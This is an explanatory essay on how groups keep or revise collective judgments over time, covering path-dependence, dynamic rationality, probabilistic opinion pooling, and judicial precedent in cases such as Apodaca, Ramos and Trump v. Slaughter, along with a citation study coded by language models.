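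Fixing the order does not prevent the other kind of manipulation, insincere voting. Suppose the government votes on taxes in January, education in February, health in March and defence in April. The minister who wants more for both health and defence, but cares more about defence, can vote against health in March. The health increase then fails, so the record does not rule out an increase for defence, which passes in April. List proved that no single member can gain from an insincere vote when the order makes no difference, provided that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it.

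In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) strengthened this result for rules that accept a proposition when a set number of members support it. Under mild conditions, such a rule is safe from insincere voting if and only if it is path-independent. In their example, a three-member government has to decide whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether to accept the principle that action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. Two members think it has none, two support action, and two accept the principle. If the government decides on action and the principle first, it has to conclude that the country has the weapons. Dietrich and List call this disturbing because a decision about what to do has settled a question of fact.

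An agenda setter can also leave questions out. Dietrich's *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (2013) shows that changing which propositions a group considers can reverse its judgment. For instance, if nobody on the original rowing committee raises P→Q, the club can put racing first and still refuse to hire a coach.

When members know they will soon leave, the timing of votes matters as much as their order. A wants a coach and expects the next committee to be less keen on racing, so A should try to settle P and P→Q before the changeover, while C should try to delay the vote on P.

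### Three ways out and their costs

List considers three ways to avoid path-dependence, each of which gives up one of the conditions in his impossibility result.

A group can stop requiring a verdict on every question. If it accepts only propositions that all its members accept, the order never matters, but any member can block a decision and the group may often reach none. A lower threshold can prevent contradictory results while leaving weak path-dependence. Dietrich and List calculated how high a threshold must be to do this if it is the same for every proposition. In a group of *n* members, it must exceed *n* − *n*/*z*, where *z* is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that is inconsistent but would become consistent if any one of them were removed. For the rowing club, that set consists of P, P→Q and not-Q, so *z* is 3 and the majority must exceed two-thirds, as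 in the tort case. A committee of nine would need seven votes. If *z* were 10, a group of a hundred would need 91. Groups whose decisions are connected by long chains of reasoning therefore need near-unanimity.

A group can also stop giving its members' opinions equal weight. If it always adopts one person's opinions, nobody else's count, but the order of decisions doesn't affect the outcome as long as that person is consistent and accepts what follows from their own opinions.

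The remaining solution is List's condition that the members can be arranged in a single line so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. Suppose everyone in the club agrees that a racing club needs a coach, and they differ only in how keen they are on racing and coaching. If they line up from most to least keen, the people who would put racing first are at one end, and those who want a coach are the same people and perhaps some of their neighbours. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its opinions are as consistent as that person's. This is List's most promising solution, but B, who wants to race without a coach, would break the pattern. The club has to forbid such combinations of opinions or hope that nobody holds them.

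None of these solutions helps the new committee, because all three remove conflicts between opinions that members hold at the same time, and its conflict is with the old committee. The old committee might have adopted P and P→Q unanimously, on the opinion of a single powerful chair, or by a majority of members who formed a perfect line. In each case the record would still imply that the club should hire a coach.

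### Letting the newest judgment win

List also mentions a *priority-to-the-present rule*, under which a group keeps its new judgment and revises the old ones to fit. Gold and List call this the modus tollens rule and call priority to the past the modus ponens rule. Under priority to the present, the three newcomers would reject the coach and then have to give up either P or P→Q. They would give up P, since they all disbelieve it and all accept P→Q.

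The original committee would find the choice harder. If it accepted P and P→Q and then voted against a coach, it would have to drop one of the first two judgments. Two members support each, and the rule does not determine which to drop. List says only that the group should revise its judgments "in a suitable manner", and does not develop the alternative further.

The order of decisions also still matters under this rule. The majority on the original committee would prevail on whichever question came last, so an agenda setter would save a favourite proposal for the end instead of trying to rule out its rivals early. If the members changed, the latest committee would always prevail.

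The rule therefore gives the record very little influence. When the members have a clear opinion on a new question, past judgments cannot change the answer and can be revised to fit it. Priority to the past gives the record too much influence, since it preserves even judgments that nobody has a reason to keep anymore.

### Questions that arrive in their own order

Later work makes path-dependence look less like a defect. In *Sequential aggregation of judgments*, Peleg and Zamir (2017) consider a parliament or cabinet that faces a series of questions, and they take the order as given. They argue that majority decisions are sequential in practice, because discussion and persuasion take time and a group can't properly settle two questions at once. Their procedure is close to List's. The group accepts whatever its earlier judgments imply and otherwise takes a majority vote, with a fixed way of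 breaking ties, so it always reaches a verdict.

Peleg and Zamir also relax the condition that a group's judgment on a proposition may depend only on its members' opinions about that proposition. They follow Dietrich's *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (2015), which allowed the judgment to depend on opinions about any relevant proposition. They count an earlier question as relevant if an answer to it could help settle the later one, either directly or through a chain of other questions. They proved that members' opinions on irrelevant questions make no difference to the result. Their approach avoids the impossibility theorem, although members can still vote insincerely.

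Peleg and Zamir proved that their procedure is the only one that meets five conditions. The procedure counts members equally, and adding later questions to the agenda never changes earlier decisions. Extra support for a proposition never causes its rejection. If earlier decisions leave a question open, the procedure treats a proposition and its negation alike, except in a tie. The fifth condition, which they call *independence of past deliberations*, is that each decision depends only on the group's earlier decisions and the members' present opinions on the question being decided.

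This condition makes it easy for a group to pass the procedure on to new members. Peleg and Zamir assume a fixed set of members, but newcomers could continue the procedure with only a list of the group's past decisions, without knowing who had voted or how.

Peleg and Zamir show that if all the members hold the same opinions on every question, the group will adopt those opinions. This guarantee would not hold after the change, however. The three newcomers at the rowing club agree on everything, but the club still concludes, against their shared opinion, that it should hire a coach. They also couldn't learn from a bare list of decisions whether their predecessors adopted P unanimously, adopted it by a single vote, or derived it from something else without voting on it.

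## Revising the group's judgments when new information arrives

A group may learn new facts that bear on questions it has already settled. Suppose a panel of climate experts has published its judgments and then receives a measurement that contradicts one of them. The panel can revise its record to fit the measurement, or its members can revise their own opinions and vote again. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, proved that under most reasonable voting rules, a group can't guarantee that both methods give the same result.

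### The condition

Dietrich and List call their condition *dynamic rationality* and write it as follows:

F(J₁|p, …, Jₙ|p) = F(J₁, …, Jₙ)|p

- **p** is the proposition that the group learns, which has to be on its agenda.
- **J₁, …, Jₙ** are the judgment sets of the *n* members. A member's judgment set contains all the propositions on the agenda that he or she accepts.
- **F** is the aggregation rule, such as majority voting, which turns the members' judgment sets into one for the group.
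- **J|p** is the judgment set that someone with judgment set J adopts after learning p. The rule that leads from J to J|p is a *revision operator*.

On the left side of the equation, the members revise their judgments and then vote. On the right side, they vote first and the group revises the result. The members and the group learn the same information and use the same revision operator.

Dietrich and List's main theorems concern revision operators that meet three requirements. The first is that anyone who learns a proposition p accepts it. The second is that anyone who already accepted p changes no judgments. The third is that anyone who had a consistent set of judgments covering every question still has one after learning p, unless p is a contradiction. One operator that meets all three requirements changes as few judgments as possible.

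### Three experts and a measurement

Let p be the proposition that the atmosphere contains more than 407 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and q the proposition that the Arctic ice will melt by 2050. The conditional p→q means that if there is that much carbon dioxide, the ice will melt by then. Unlike the conditional in the rowing club example, this one can be false when p is false. An expert can therefore hold any combination of views except accepting p and p→q while rejecting q.

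| | p, before | p→q, before | q, before | p, after | p→q, after | q, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 3 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The measurement shows that p is true. Experts 1 and 3 only have to change their minds about p. Expert 2, who accepted p→q but rejected q, must also change one of those judgments, because p and p→q together imply q. Either change would be equally small, and Dietrich and List assume that such people keep the conditional. Expert 2 therefore accepts q, as Expert 1 already did, having expected the ice to melt for some other reason. A new vote then commits the panel to q.

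If the panel instead revises its record, it starts from having rejected p, p→q and q. It must now accept p, but it can consistently keep rejecting p→q and q. The panel then holds that the ice will not melt by 2050.

The results differ because Expert 2 believes the conditional. The other two experts outvoted Expert 2, so the record omits this belief, but once the experts know that p is true, it adds a vote for q. A list of majority decisions leaves out minority opinions that new information can make decisive.

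### Why other voting rules fail too

Dietrich and List's first theorem covers rules that accept a proposition when enough members support it, with the same threshold for every proposition. Suppose the agenda includes a set of three or more propositions that are jointly inconsistent but become consistent if any one is removed. Then no such rule with a threshold below unanimity is dynamically rational under any revision operator that meets the three requirements. Almost any agenda of connected questions contains such a set. For the panel, the set is p, p→q and not-q.

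The general theorem extends this result to every aggregation rule that meets five conditions. Two come from List and Pettit's impossibility theorem: universal domain, which allows members any consistent opinions, and systematicity, which makes the group decide each proposition separately and in the same way. The other three are:

- **Non-imposition:** the result is not the same whatever the members think.
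- **Monotonicity:** extra support for a proposition that the group accepts never causes the group to reject it.
- **Non-oligarchy:** there is no fixed set of members such that the group accepts exactly what all of them accept. This excludes dictatorship, where the set has one member, and the unanimity rule, where it includes everyone.

None of the five conditions requires the group's judgments to be consistent, so a group can't escape the theorem by tolerating contradictions.

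A rowing club can illustrate the proof. Its committee has nine members and needs seven votes to accept a proposition. P is again the proposition that the club should put racing first, and Q is the proposition that it should hire a coach.

| Members | P | P→Q | Q | Q after learning P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five | Yes | No | No | No |

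The committee accepts P and not-Q by seven votes each, and takes no view on the conditional. Someone then finds a founding deed that commits the club to racing, which everyone agrees establishes P. The club's record already includes P, so revising it changes nothing and the club still rejects a coach. But the two members who denied P must now give up either P→Q or not-Q. If they give up not-Q, its support falls from seven to five, and a new vote leaves the question of the coach open. If they give up the conditional instead, we can construct a similar committee in which the conditional loses its majority.

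The general proof replaces the number seven with *winning coalitions*, which are sets of members whose agreement is enough for the group to accept a proposition. Unless the rule is an oligarchy, at least two different winning coalitions would each stop winning if any member left. The other conditions ensure that these coalitions overlap. In the example, the seven who accept P are one such coalition and the seven who reject the coach are another. After the news, only the five who belong to both still reject the coach, and they are too few to form a winning coalition.

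Dietrich and List show that dropping any one of the five conditions makes dynamic rationality possible, but most of the resulting rules are of little practical use. One accepts every proposition on the agenda, including contradictory ones. Another accepts a proposition when an odd number of members support it. Dropping universal domain is more useful. If the propositions can be ordered from left to right so that each member accepts an unbroken stretch of them, the majority's judgments are those of the member in the middle. With a suitable revision operator, the same member is still in the middle after everyone learns p, so revising the group's judgments gives the same result as aggregating the members' revised judgments.

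### The premise-based exception

The exception that Dietrich and List take most seriously gives up systematicity and relaxes the requirements on revision. The group uses the premise-based procedure, voting on the premises and deriving the conclusions. Everyone revises in the same way, by reconsidering each premise separately and then working out what follows. If learning something twice has no more effect than learning it once, and the group accepts any verdict on a premise that all its members share, the two routes always lead to the same judgments.

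The proof proceeds one premise at a time. New information either changes no one's judgment on a premise, so the vote on it can't change, or moves everyone on one side to the other. In the second case the members become unanimous, and the group's revised judgment matches theirs. The members and the group derive their conclusions from the premises in the same way, so they also agree on the conclusions.

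A drawback of premise-based revision is that the group learns in an odd way. Suppose the climate panel treats p and p→q as its premises and then learns q directly, perhaps because the ice melts early. The panel need not accept q, because this method derives every conclusion from the premises and ignores direct evidence for it. The method can also leave questions unanswered. After the carbon dioxide measurement, the panel accepts p and rejects p→q, which leaves q undecided. Expert 1 also has to stop believing q, since that belief did not rest on the premises.

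Revising premises separately can also produce contradictions if the premises are logically connected. The method works best when the premises are independent and together determine every conclusion, as causation and duty of care do in the tort case. Dietrich and List leave open how serious the method's drawbacks are in general.

### When the members have changed

Dietrich and List's theorems assume that a group's members stay the same, but we can still infer something from them about changes in membership.

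Suppose all three climate experts retire after publishing their judgments but before the measurement arrives. If the panel revises its record, the new experts need only the record and the revision operator. The panel will conclude that the ice won't melt by 2050, even if the new experts disagree. If the panel votes again, the result depends on the new experts' opinions, and the retired experts' opinions matter only where they have persuaded their successors.

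These routes can diverge even when newcomers agree with their predecessors. The original three experts would have reversed the panel's verdict themselves if they had stayed and voted again. An observer who sees a new panel abandon an old judgment after new evidence therefore can't conclude that the change of members caused it, because the newcomers may have started with the same opinions as the people they replaced.

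The premise-based exception does not stop new members from overturning a group's recorded judgments either. Suppose the court in the tort case has found the defendant liable by the premise-based procedure, and new evidence confirms that his negligence caused the injury. With the original judges, he remains liable whether the court revises its record or votes again. If three new judges replace them and all think he had no duty of care, a new vote clears him, but revising the record still leaves him liable.

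Dietrich and List consider whether a group could give up dynamic rationality and vote only once. Under what they call the *ex-ante approach*, the group votes at the start and afterwards only revises the result. Under the *ex-post approach*, it votes after all the information has arrived and has no view until then. They object that anyone who controls the timing of the vote or of the information could influence the outcome, and that no moment is obviously right for the vote when information keeps arriving. They also appeal to a democratic principle that a group's judgments should always depend on its members' current judgments.

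The ex-ante approach violates this principle, as does any arrangement that lets a group's judgments outlast its members' agreement with them. The principle is attractive for an expert panel, since people consult the panel to find out what experts now think, but much less so for a club that has promised its neighbours a loan and wants them to rely on the promise.

### Groups that hold probabilities

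The same problem arises when members have degrees of belief. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) imagine that the board of Acme Corp is evenly split over two factories. Half the directors give an anvil factory a two-thirds chance of success and a balloon factory a one-third chance. The other half reverse these figures, and everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent. The board adopts the arithmetic average of the directors' probabilities.

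A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one of the two factories succeeds. Every director thinks the chance of this is 5/9, so the board accepts. The anvil factory fails, and the broker then offers a second bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The directors' average probability for this is one half, so the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds.

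If the board had updated its own earlier probabilities instead, it would have refused the second bet. Its averages before the news were 1/2 for the anvil factory failing and 4/18 for both factories failing. Dividing 4/18 by 1/2 gives a 4/9 chance that the balloon factory fails given that the anvil factory has failed, which is too low to justify paying $18,000. The chance is below one half because the directors who expected the anvil factory to fail were also more confident in the balloon factory. Russell and colleagues show that, with a weighted arithmetic average, updating before averaging is guaranteed to give the same result as updating after averaging only if one member has all the weight.

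Geometric averaging does better. For each possible state of the world ω, the group multiplies its members' probabilities together, raising each to the power of that member's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(ω) = c · P₁(ω)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(ω)^wₙ, where w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that new information multiplies each member's probability for ω by some factor L(ω), before rescaling. In the weighted geometric average, these factors combine to give L(ω) raised to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which equals L(ω) because the weights sum to 1. Updating the group's probability multiplies it by the same factor, so the result is the same whether the group averages or updates first.

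Geometric averaging has its own problem. With equal weights, it gives each of Acme's four possible outcomes a probability of 1/4, so the probability that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. The board would then refuse the first bet, although every director favours it. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid both problems while treating all members and all possible states alike.

Arithmetic averaging gives the same result before or after the members update on new information if they already agreed on how likely that information was. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people all think there is a 70 per cent chance that population ageing is straining health care and pensions, but disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers. If they learn that ageing is causing the strain,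 averaging before or after they update gives a probability of about 67 per cent that the country needs the policies.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, questions whether averaging opinions before updating them should always give the same result as averaging them afterwards. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 per cent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe, so averaging their new opinions gives each possibility a probability of one half. But Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less. Averaging their original opinions and then updating takes this into account, and gives a severe outbreak a probability of 10/11. If two newcomers with the same current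 opinions replaced Alice and Bob, averaging the newcomers' opinions would still give the even split, and the group would need its earlier record to know that Bob had predicted the outbreak and Alice had not.

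## Precedent in courts whose judges change

Courts usually publish reasons along with their rulings, so a new judge inherits more than a bare list of past decisions, which is sometimes all a new committee member needs to carry on the committee's work. Lawyers have long argued about how much weight the rulings and the reasons should each carry. The doctrine that a court should stand by its earlier decisions, called *stare decisis*, applies even to judges who took no part in those decisions and think them wrong.

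### What a decision leaves behind

A court's ruling settles the dispute between the parties, for example by upholding a conviction or awarding damages. The reasoning on which the ruling depends (the *ratio decidendi*) governs later cases involving other people. Later judges are free to ignore remarks that weren't needed to reach the ruling (*dicta*).

How tightly a precedent binds a court depends on which court set it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), Justice Brett Kavanaugh drew the usual distinction between two kinds of stare decisis. *Vertical* stare decisis requires lower courts to follow higher ones, and he called it absolute. *Horizontal* stare decisis is the respect a court owes its own earlier decisions, and it allows exceptions.

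The litigation behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) involved both kinds. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without alleging any of the faults that the statute required for dismissal. A trial judge held the dismissal unlawful because the Supreme Court had upheld that restriction for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. For the same reason, an appeals panel thought the government had no prospect of success. The Supreme Court was free to reconsider its own decision, and in June 2026 it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

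Judges who dislike a precedent can follow it anyway. They can also *distinguish* it, which means pointing to a difference between the earlier case and the current one that justifies a different result. If their own court set the precedent, they may be able to *overrule* it, after which it no longer governs new cases.

### Horty's reason model

Since no two cases are exactly alike, distinguishing might seem to let judges escape any precedent they like. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, examined how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom in new circumstances. In his *reason model*, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out formally, a precedent has three parts:

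- **The facts:** a set of factors, each of which favours one side.
- **The outcome:** the side that won.
- **The reason:** those factors favouring the winner that the judge thought sufficient to support the outcome, given everything on the other side.

The decision therefore ranks the court's reason above all the factors that favored the losing side, taken together. A later court may decide a new case either way, as long as its ranking doesn't contradict those already on record.

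Suppose a company accuses a former employee of taking a trade secret. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company kept the secret locked up, but competitors could have worked it out by taking the product apart. The court rules for the company and cites the agreement as its reason. Then all its judges retire, and their successors hear two more cases.

| | Favours the company | Favours the employee | Ruling |
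|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Agreement, security measures | Product can be taken apart | Company, because of the agreement |
| Case 2 | Agreement | Product can be taken apart | Must be for the company |
| Case 3 | Agreement | Product can be taken apart, company told outsiders | Open |

In Case 2, the new judges may think that nobody can own a secret that a competitor could discover by taking the product apart. But to rule for the employee, they would have to rank that factor above the agreement, and the first court ranked the agreement higher. The lack of security measures makes no difference, because the first court did not rely on such measures.

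In Case 3, the company had also told outsiders about the secret. The first court never weighed an agreement against such a disclosure, so the new judges may rule for the employee, as long as their reason includes the disclosure. If they give the disclosure alone as their reason, they add a ranking of their own, and from then on disclosure outweighs an agreement.

The new judges are bound in Case 2 only because the first court relied on the agreement alone. If it had relied on the agreement and the security measures together, they could decide Case 2 either way. Horty's *result model* treats every precedent as if the court had relied on all the factors favouring the winner, so a precedent controls only cases that are at least as strong for the same side.

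Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, discusses courts that avoid a precedent by reinterpreting it to depend on facts that the first court did not mention in its reasons. For example, the judges in Case 2 could claim that the first ruling had depended on the security measures all along. Mullins argues that this practice exposes the reason model to criticism from opposite sides. The practice also matters for persistence, because an inherited reason does not bind judges very firmly if they may rewrite it.

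A court that follows the reason model resembles a group under the priority-to-the-past rule, but its past decisions bind it less, because one new factor favoring the side that lost before can be enough to reopen a question. Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that we should think of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons rather than making and changing rules. No judge has to plan this ranking or agree with all of it, and judges appointed a century apart can each contribute a few comparisons.

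Precedents are harder to follow when they already contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one ruling favours the plaintiff, and another favours the defendant even though the plaintiff's case was stronger than in the first. A third case should then go to the plaintiff because of the first precedent and to the defendant because of the second. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) offers a partial solution, which is to let later judges discard a decision that ignored a binding precedent from a higher court.

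### A result without a shared reason

The reason model assumes that the court had a reason, but a court of nine may not have one. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could convict someone when one or two of the twelve jurors voted to acquit. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees trial by an impartial jury, and in 1968 the Court had held that the Fourteenth Amendment extends this guarantee to the states. The justices divided as follows:

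| Question | Four justices | Justice Powell | Four justices | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Sixth Amendment require a unanimous verdict? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, 5–4 |
| Does the jury right bind the states in full? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 8–1 |
| Must state juries be unanimous? | No | No | Yes | No, 5–4 |

This was a discursive dilemma, like the tort case. The Court went by the votes on the result, so Apodaca's conviction stood. Under a premise-based procedure, it would have overturned the conviction. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, believed that a right could give less protection against a state than against the federal government. The Court had rejected that view in precedents almost a decade old, which he openly declined to follow.

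Oregon and Louisiana relied on the result for the next 48 years and tried thousands of cases under their rules. One defendant, Evangelisto Ramos, received a life sentence without parole after a Louisiana jury found him guilty by ten votes to two. When the U.S. Supreme Court heard his challenge, none of the justices of 1972 was still on it. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three, but its members disagreed about what, if anything, their predecessors had settled.

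Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, answered that *Apodaca* had settled only Apodaca's own case. He argued that a decision usually affects later cases through its reasoning, and no reasoning in *Apodaca* had won a majority. Only Powell's opinion could explain the result, he said, and if that opinion were binding, a single justice could overturn what the Court had repeatedly held.

Gorsuch imagined a Court split four to four on whether police need a warrant to read someone's email. The ninth justice thinks they do, but she also thinks courts should exclude illegally obtained evidence only in trials for serious crimes, a view the Court's precedents reject. Her vote decides a case about a minor crime. Gorsuch suggested that, on the dissenters' view, her theory about excluding evidence could then become the law.

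Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two others, replied that if *Apodaca* was never a precedent, the whole legal profession had been under an illusion for 48 years. He thought the result alone was enough to make it one. Five justices had agreed that when a state jury convicts by at least ten votes to two, a defendant's objection that the verdict was not unanimous fails. Alito also cited the rule from *Marks v. United States* (1977) that when no reasoning has majority support, the holding is the position of the justices who supported the judgment on the narrowest grounds.

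Gorsuch answered that Alito's description of the result included Powell's theory. The other four justices who upheld the conviction had not limited their view to state courts, so only Powell's reasoning explained why the rule should apply in those courts and not in federal trials.

Kavanaugh wrote that a decision's result and its reasoning each bind later courts independently. *Apodaca* (1972) was therefore a precedent until the Court overruled it, and he voted to overrule it. By his count, six justices treated its result as a precedent, and a different group of six overruled it.

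The dispute depends on a choice that theorists of courts also face. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager say a court could be coherent in the way a single person is either within one decision or across decisions over time, and in either its reasons or its outcomes. In their reading, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin cares only about outcomes over time. His ideal judge, Hercules, looks for the best principle that fits what earlier courts did, whatever reasons they gave. Pettit starts from reasons within a single decision, though Kornhauser and Sager think this commits him to coherence across cases too. They argue that when reasons and outcomes conflict, a court can't have both kinds of coherence, so anyone who prefers one has to defend it on grounds other than coherence.

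Neither preference makes *Apodaca* easy to follow. A judge who goes by reasons finds that the reasons with majority support contradict the result. A judge who goes by outcomes needs a principle that lets state juries convict by ten to two but requires federal juries to be unanimous, and that leads back to Powell's theory, which his eight colleagues rejected. Hercules could treat the decision as a mistake, as Dworkin allows, but then it would not guide later judges.

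*Apodaca* therefore shaped what courts did for decades, although it was never clear what the Supreme Court believed about juries. Nobody on the Court in 2020 argued that *Apodaca* was right. Alito and the two justices who joined his dissent in *Ramos* would have kept it mainly because two states had relied on it in so many trials. Their position was much like that of D, E and F, the party newcomers who keep a tax pledge they all reject.

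Overruling *Apodaca* did not undo all those trials either. The following year, in an opinion by Kavanaugh, the U.S. Supreme Court said *Ramos* had repudiated *Apodaca* but declined to apply the new rule to convictions that were already final.

### When the Supreme Court overrules itself

In *Ramos*, Kavanaugh listed seven factors the Court had considered in earlier cases when deciding whether to overrule a precedent. They are the quality of the precedent's reasoning, its consistency with other decisions, changes in the law, changes in the facts, how workable its rule is, how far people have relied on it, and its age. He complained that the Court had no consistent method for combining them, and reduced them to three questions. Was the decision egregiously wrong? Has it had significant bad effects? Would overruling it unduly upset the expectations of people who reasonably relied on it?

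The Court is more reluctant to overrule precedents that interpret statutes, because Congress can correct those by passing a new law, while correcting an interpretation of the Constitution takes an amendment or an overruling. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects the usual weighing of factors in deciding whether to overrule a precedent. He would follow a precedent that is a permissible reading of the law and abandon one that is demonstrably wrong.

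A change of judges is not among the factors, and the doctrine is partly meant to stop such a change from mattering. Kavanaugh quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who did not want the law to "waver with every new judge's opinion". The Court therefore requires some reason for overruling beyond the belief that the precedent was wrong. But the present judges decide whether a decision was *egregiously* wrong, so a new bench can answer Kavanaugh's first question differently even if neither the law nor the facts have changed.

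In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion by overruling *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). Alito, writing for the majority, considered five factors: the nature of the earlier error, the quality of the reasoning, the workability of the rules, their effect on other areas of law, and the absence of concrete reliance. The three dissenters replied that the Court was changing course only because its membership had changed. Of the justices who decided *Casey*, only Thomas remained, and he had wanted to overrule *Roe* in 1992.

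In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. It added that past rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remained precedents, even though it had rejected the reasoning behind them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a decision binds later courts only through its reasoning.

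*Humphrey's Executor* lost most of its force before the Supreme Court overruled it. In 1935 the justices held unanimously that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied the decision broadly to protect members of multimember boards. Later the Court came to regard work like the commissioners' as executive, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the precedent to new kinds of agency.

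In 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that hardly anything was left to overrule. He considered four factors and found that all favoured overruling. In his view, the decision was poorly reasoned and inconsistent with later cases, and judges could not agree on which agencies it protected. The Court had partly created this inconsistency itself, since each bench that narrows a precedent gives a later bench more grounds for abandoning it.

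Congress had relied on the decision in designing agencies, but Roberts did not count this as legitimate reliance because, in his view, Congress had used the precedent to take power that the Constitution gives to the President. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two others, argued that ordinary Americans and regulated companies had relied on it as well. *A President Unbound* criticizes the majority for giving stare decisis little weight, if any.

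In *Ramos*, *Dobbs* and *Slaughter*, the majority found that every factor it considered pointed towards overruling. This suggests that the factors do little to constrain a determined majority, though the Court overruled precedent in all three cases. The Court has also kept precedents that litigants asked it to abandon, as in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015), where it left an old rule about patent royalties for Congress to change.

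The Library of Congress lists well over 200 Supreme Court decisions overruled since 1810, a small share of the many thousands the Court has made. Justice Kavanaugh named 30 landmark rulings from 1937 to 2015 that overturned earlier ones, including *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which rejected racial segregation in public schools.

From 1898, the House of Lords, whose judicial members formed Britain's highest court, treated its own decisions as binding, so that only Parliament could correct them. This came close to the priority-to-the-past rule, although the judges could still distinguish earlier cases. In July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, announced in a Practice Statement on behalf of the judges that they would still treat past decisions as normally binding, but would depart from one when that seemed right. They would consider the risk of upsetting contracts, property settlements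 and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

The judges announced this change rather than making it in a ruling, so they did not have to overrule the precedent that forbade overruling. In 2009 a new Supreme Court replaced the House of Lords as the final court of appeal and kept the policy, which has therefore outlasted both the judges who adopted it and the court they sat on.

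### How later judges cite divided decisions

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses citations to test whether a court has a mind that we cannot reduce to its members' opinions. It examines Supreme Court cases in which a majority agreed on a reason for the result but disagreed about the premises behind it. In *Apodaca*, for example, five justices agreed that states could accept divided jury verdicts. Four of them thought the Sixth Amendment does not require unanimity, while Powell thought it does but that states did not have to honour the right in full.

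The test is based on the argument that if the Court has a rational mind of its own, later judges should give the premises as much authority as the shared reason, because a rational agent holds its views on some basis. If the Court's views are only those of its majorities, the shared reason should carry more weight than the premises.

An earlier study had found 146 discursive dilemmas in decisions from 1946 to 2010, but only five had the necessary shared reason. A wider search with OpenAI's o3 model produced 24 candidates, of which 15 passed a manual check. These included four of the original five, and adding the fifth made 16 cases. Two were too recent for the citation database, which left 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified each later citation of a reason or premise as positive, negative or neutral. The scores measure the balance of positive over negative citations and exclude neutral ones.

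In each case, the test compares the shared reason with two premises, one from the plurality (the group that announced the judgment) and one from the justices who concurred for a different reason.

| Shared reason compared with | Median difference in score | Cases higher / lower / tied | Effect size | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality's premise | 0.034 | 9 / 3 / 2 | 0.59 | about 0.04 |
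| Concurrence's premise | 0.030 | 11 / 2 / 1 | 0.74 | about 0.02 |

The effect sizes can range from −1 to 1 and give more weight to larger differences. The paper interprets 0.59 as roughly an 80 per cent chance that the shared reason scores higher than the plurality's premise in a randomly chosen case, but the shared reason scored higher in only 9 of the 14 cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that median difference also starts at zero.

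The joint result is weaker. The shared reason scored higher than both premises in only 7 of the 14 cases (confidence interval about 27 to 73 per cent). A joint test gives a p-value of 0.07 if ties are left out and 0.21 if they are counted against the hypothesis.

The paper concludes that the Court's views are continuous with those of its members. The results fit this conclusion, but also several others. The shared reason is always one step closer to the result than the premises are, so judges may cite it more favourably because it is easier to apply or less controversial. The paper describes a manual check on the selection of cases but none on GPT-5's coding of the citations. The sample also excludes dilemmas in which no reason had majority support, where a court's collective view is hardest to identify.

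A defender of group minds can also reject the prediction. The paper treats the plurality as speaking for the Court, which would make the plurality's premise the Court's own. But only a majority can speak for the Court, so List and Pettit could say that the Court never adopted the premise. They would then have to accept a gap in the Court's reasons, which is awkward because they think a group agent must generally avoid such gaps. Still, an agent can have a few gaps and remain an agent. The study is therefore modest evidence against the claim that dilemmas force us to recognise irreducible group minds, but it does not show that courts lack them.

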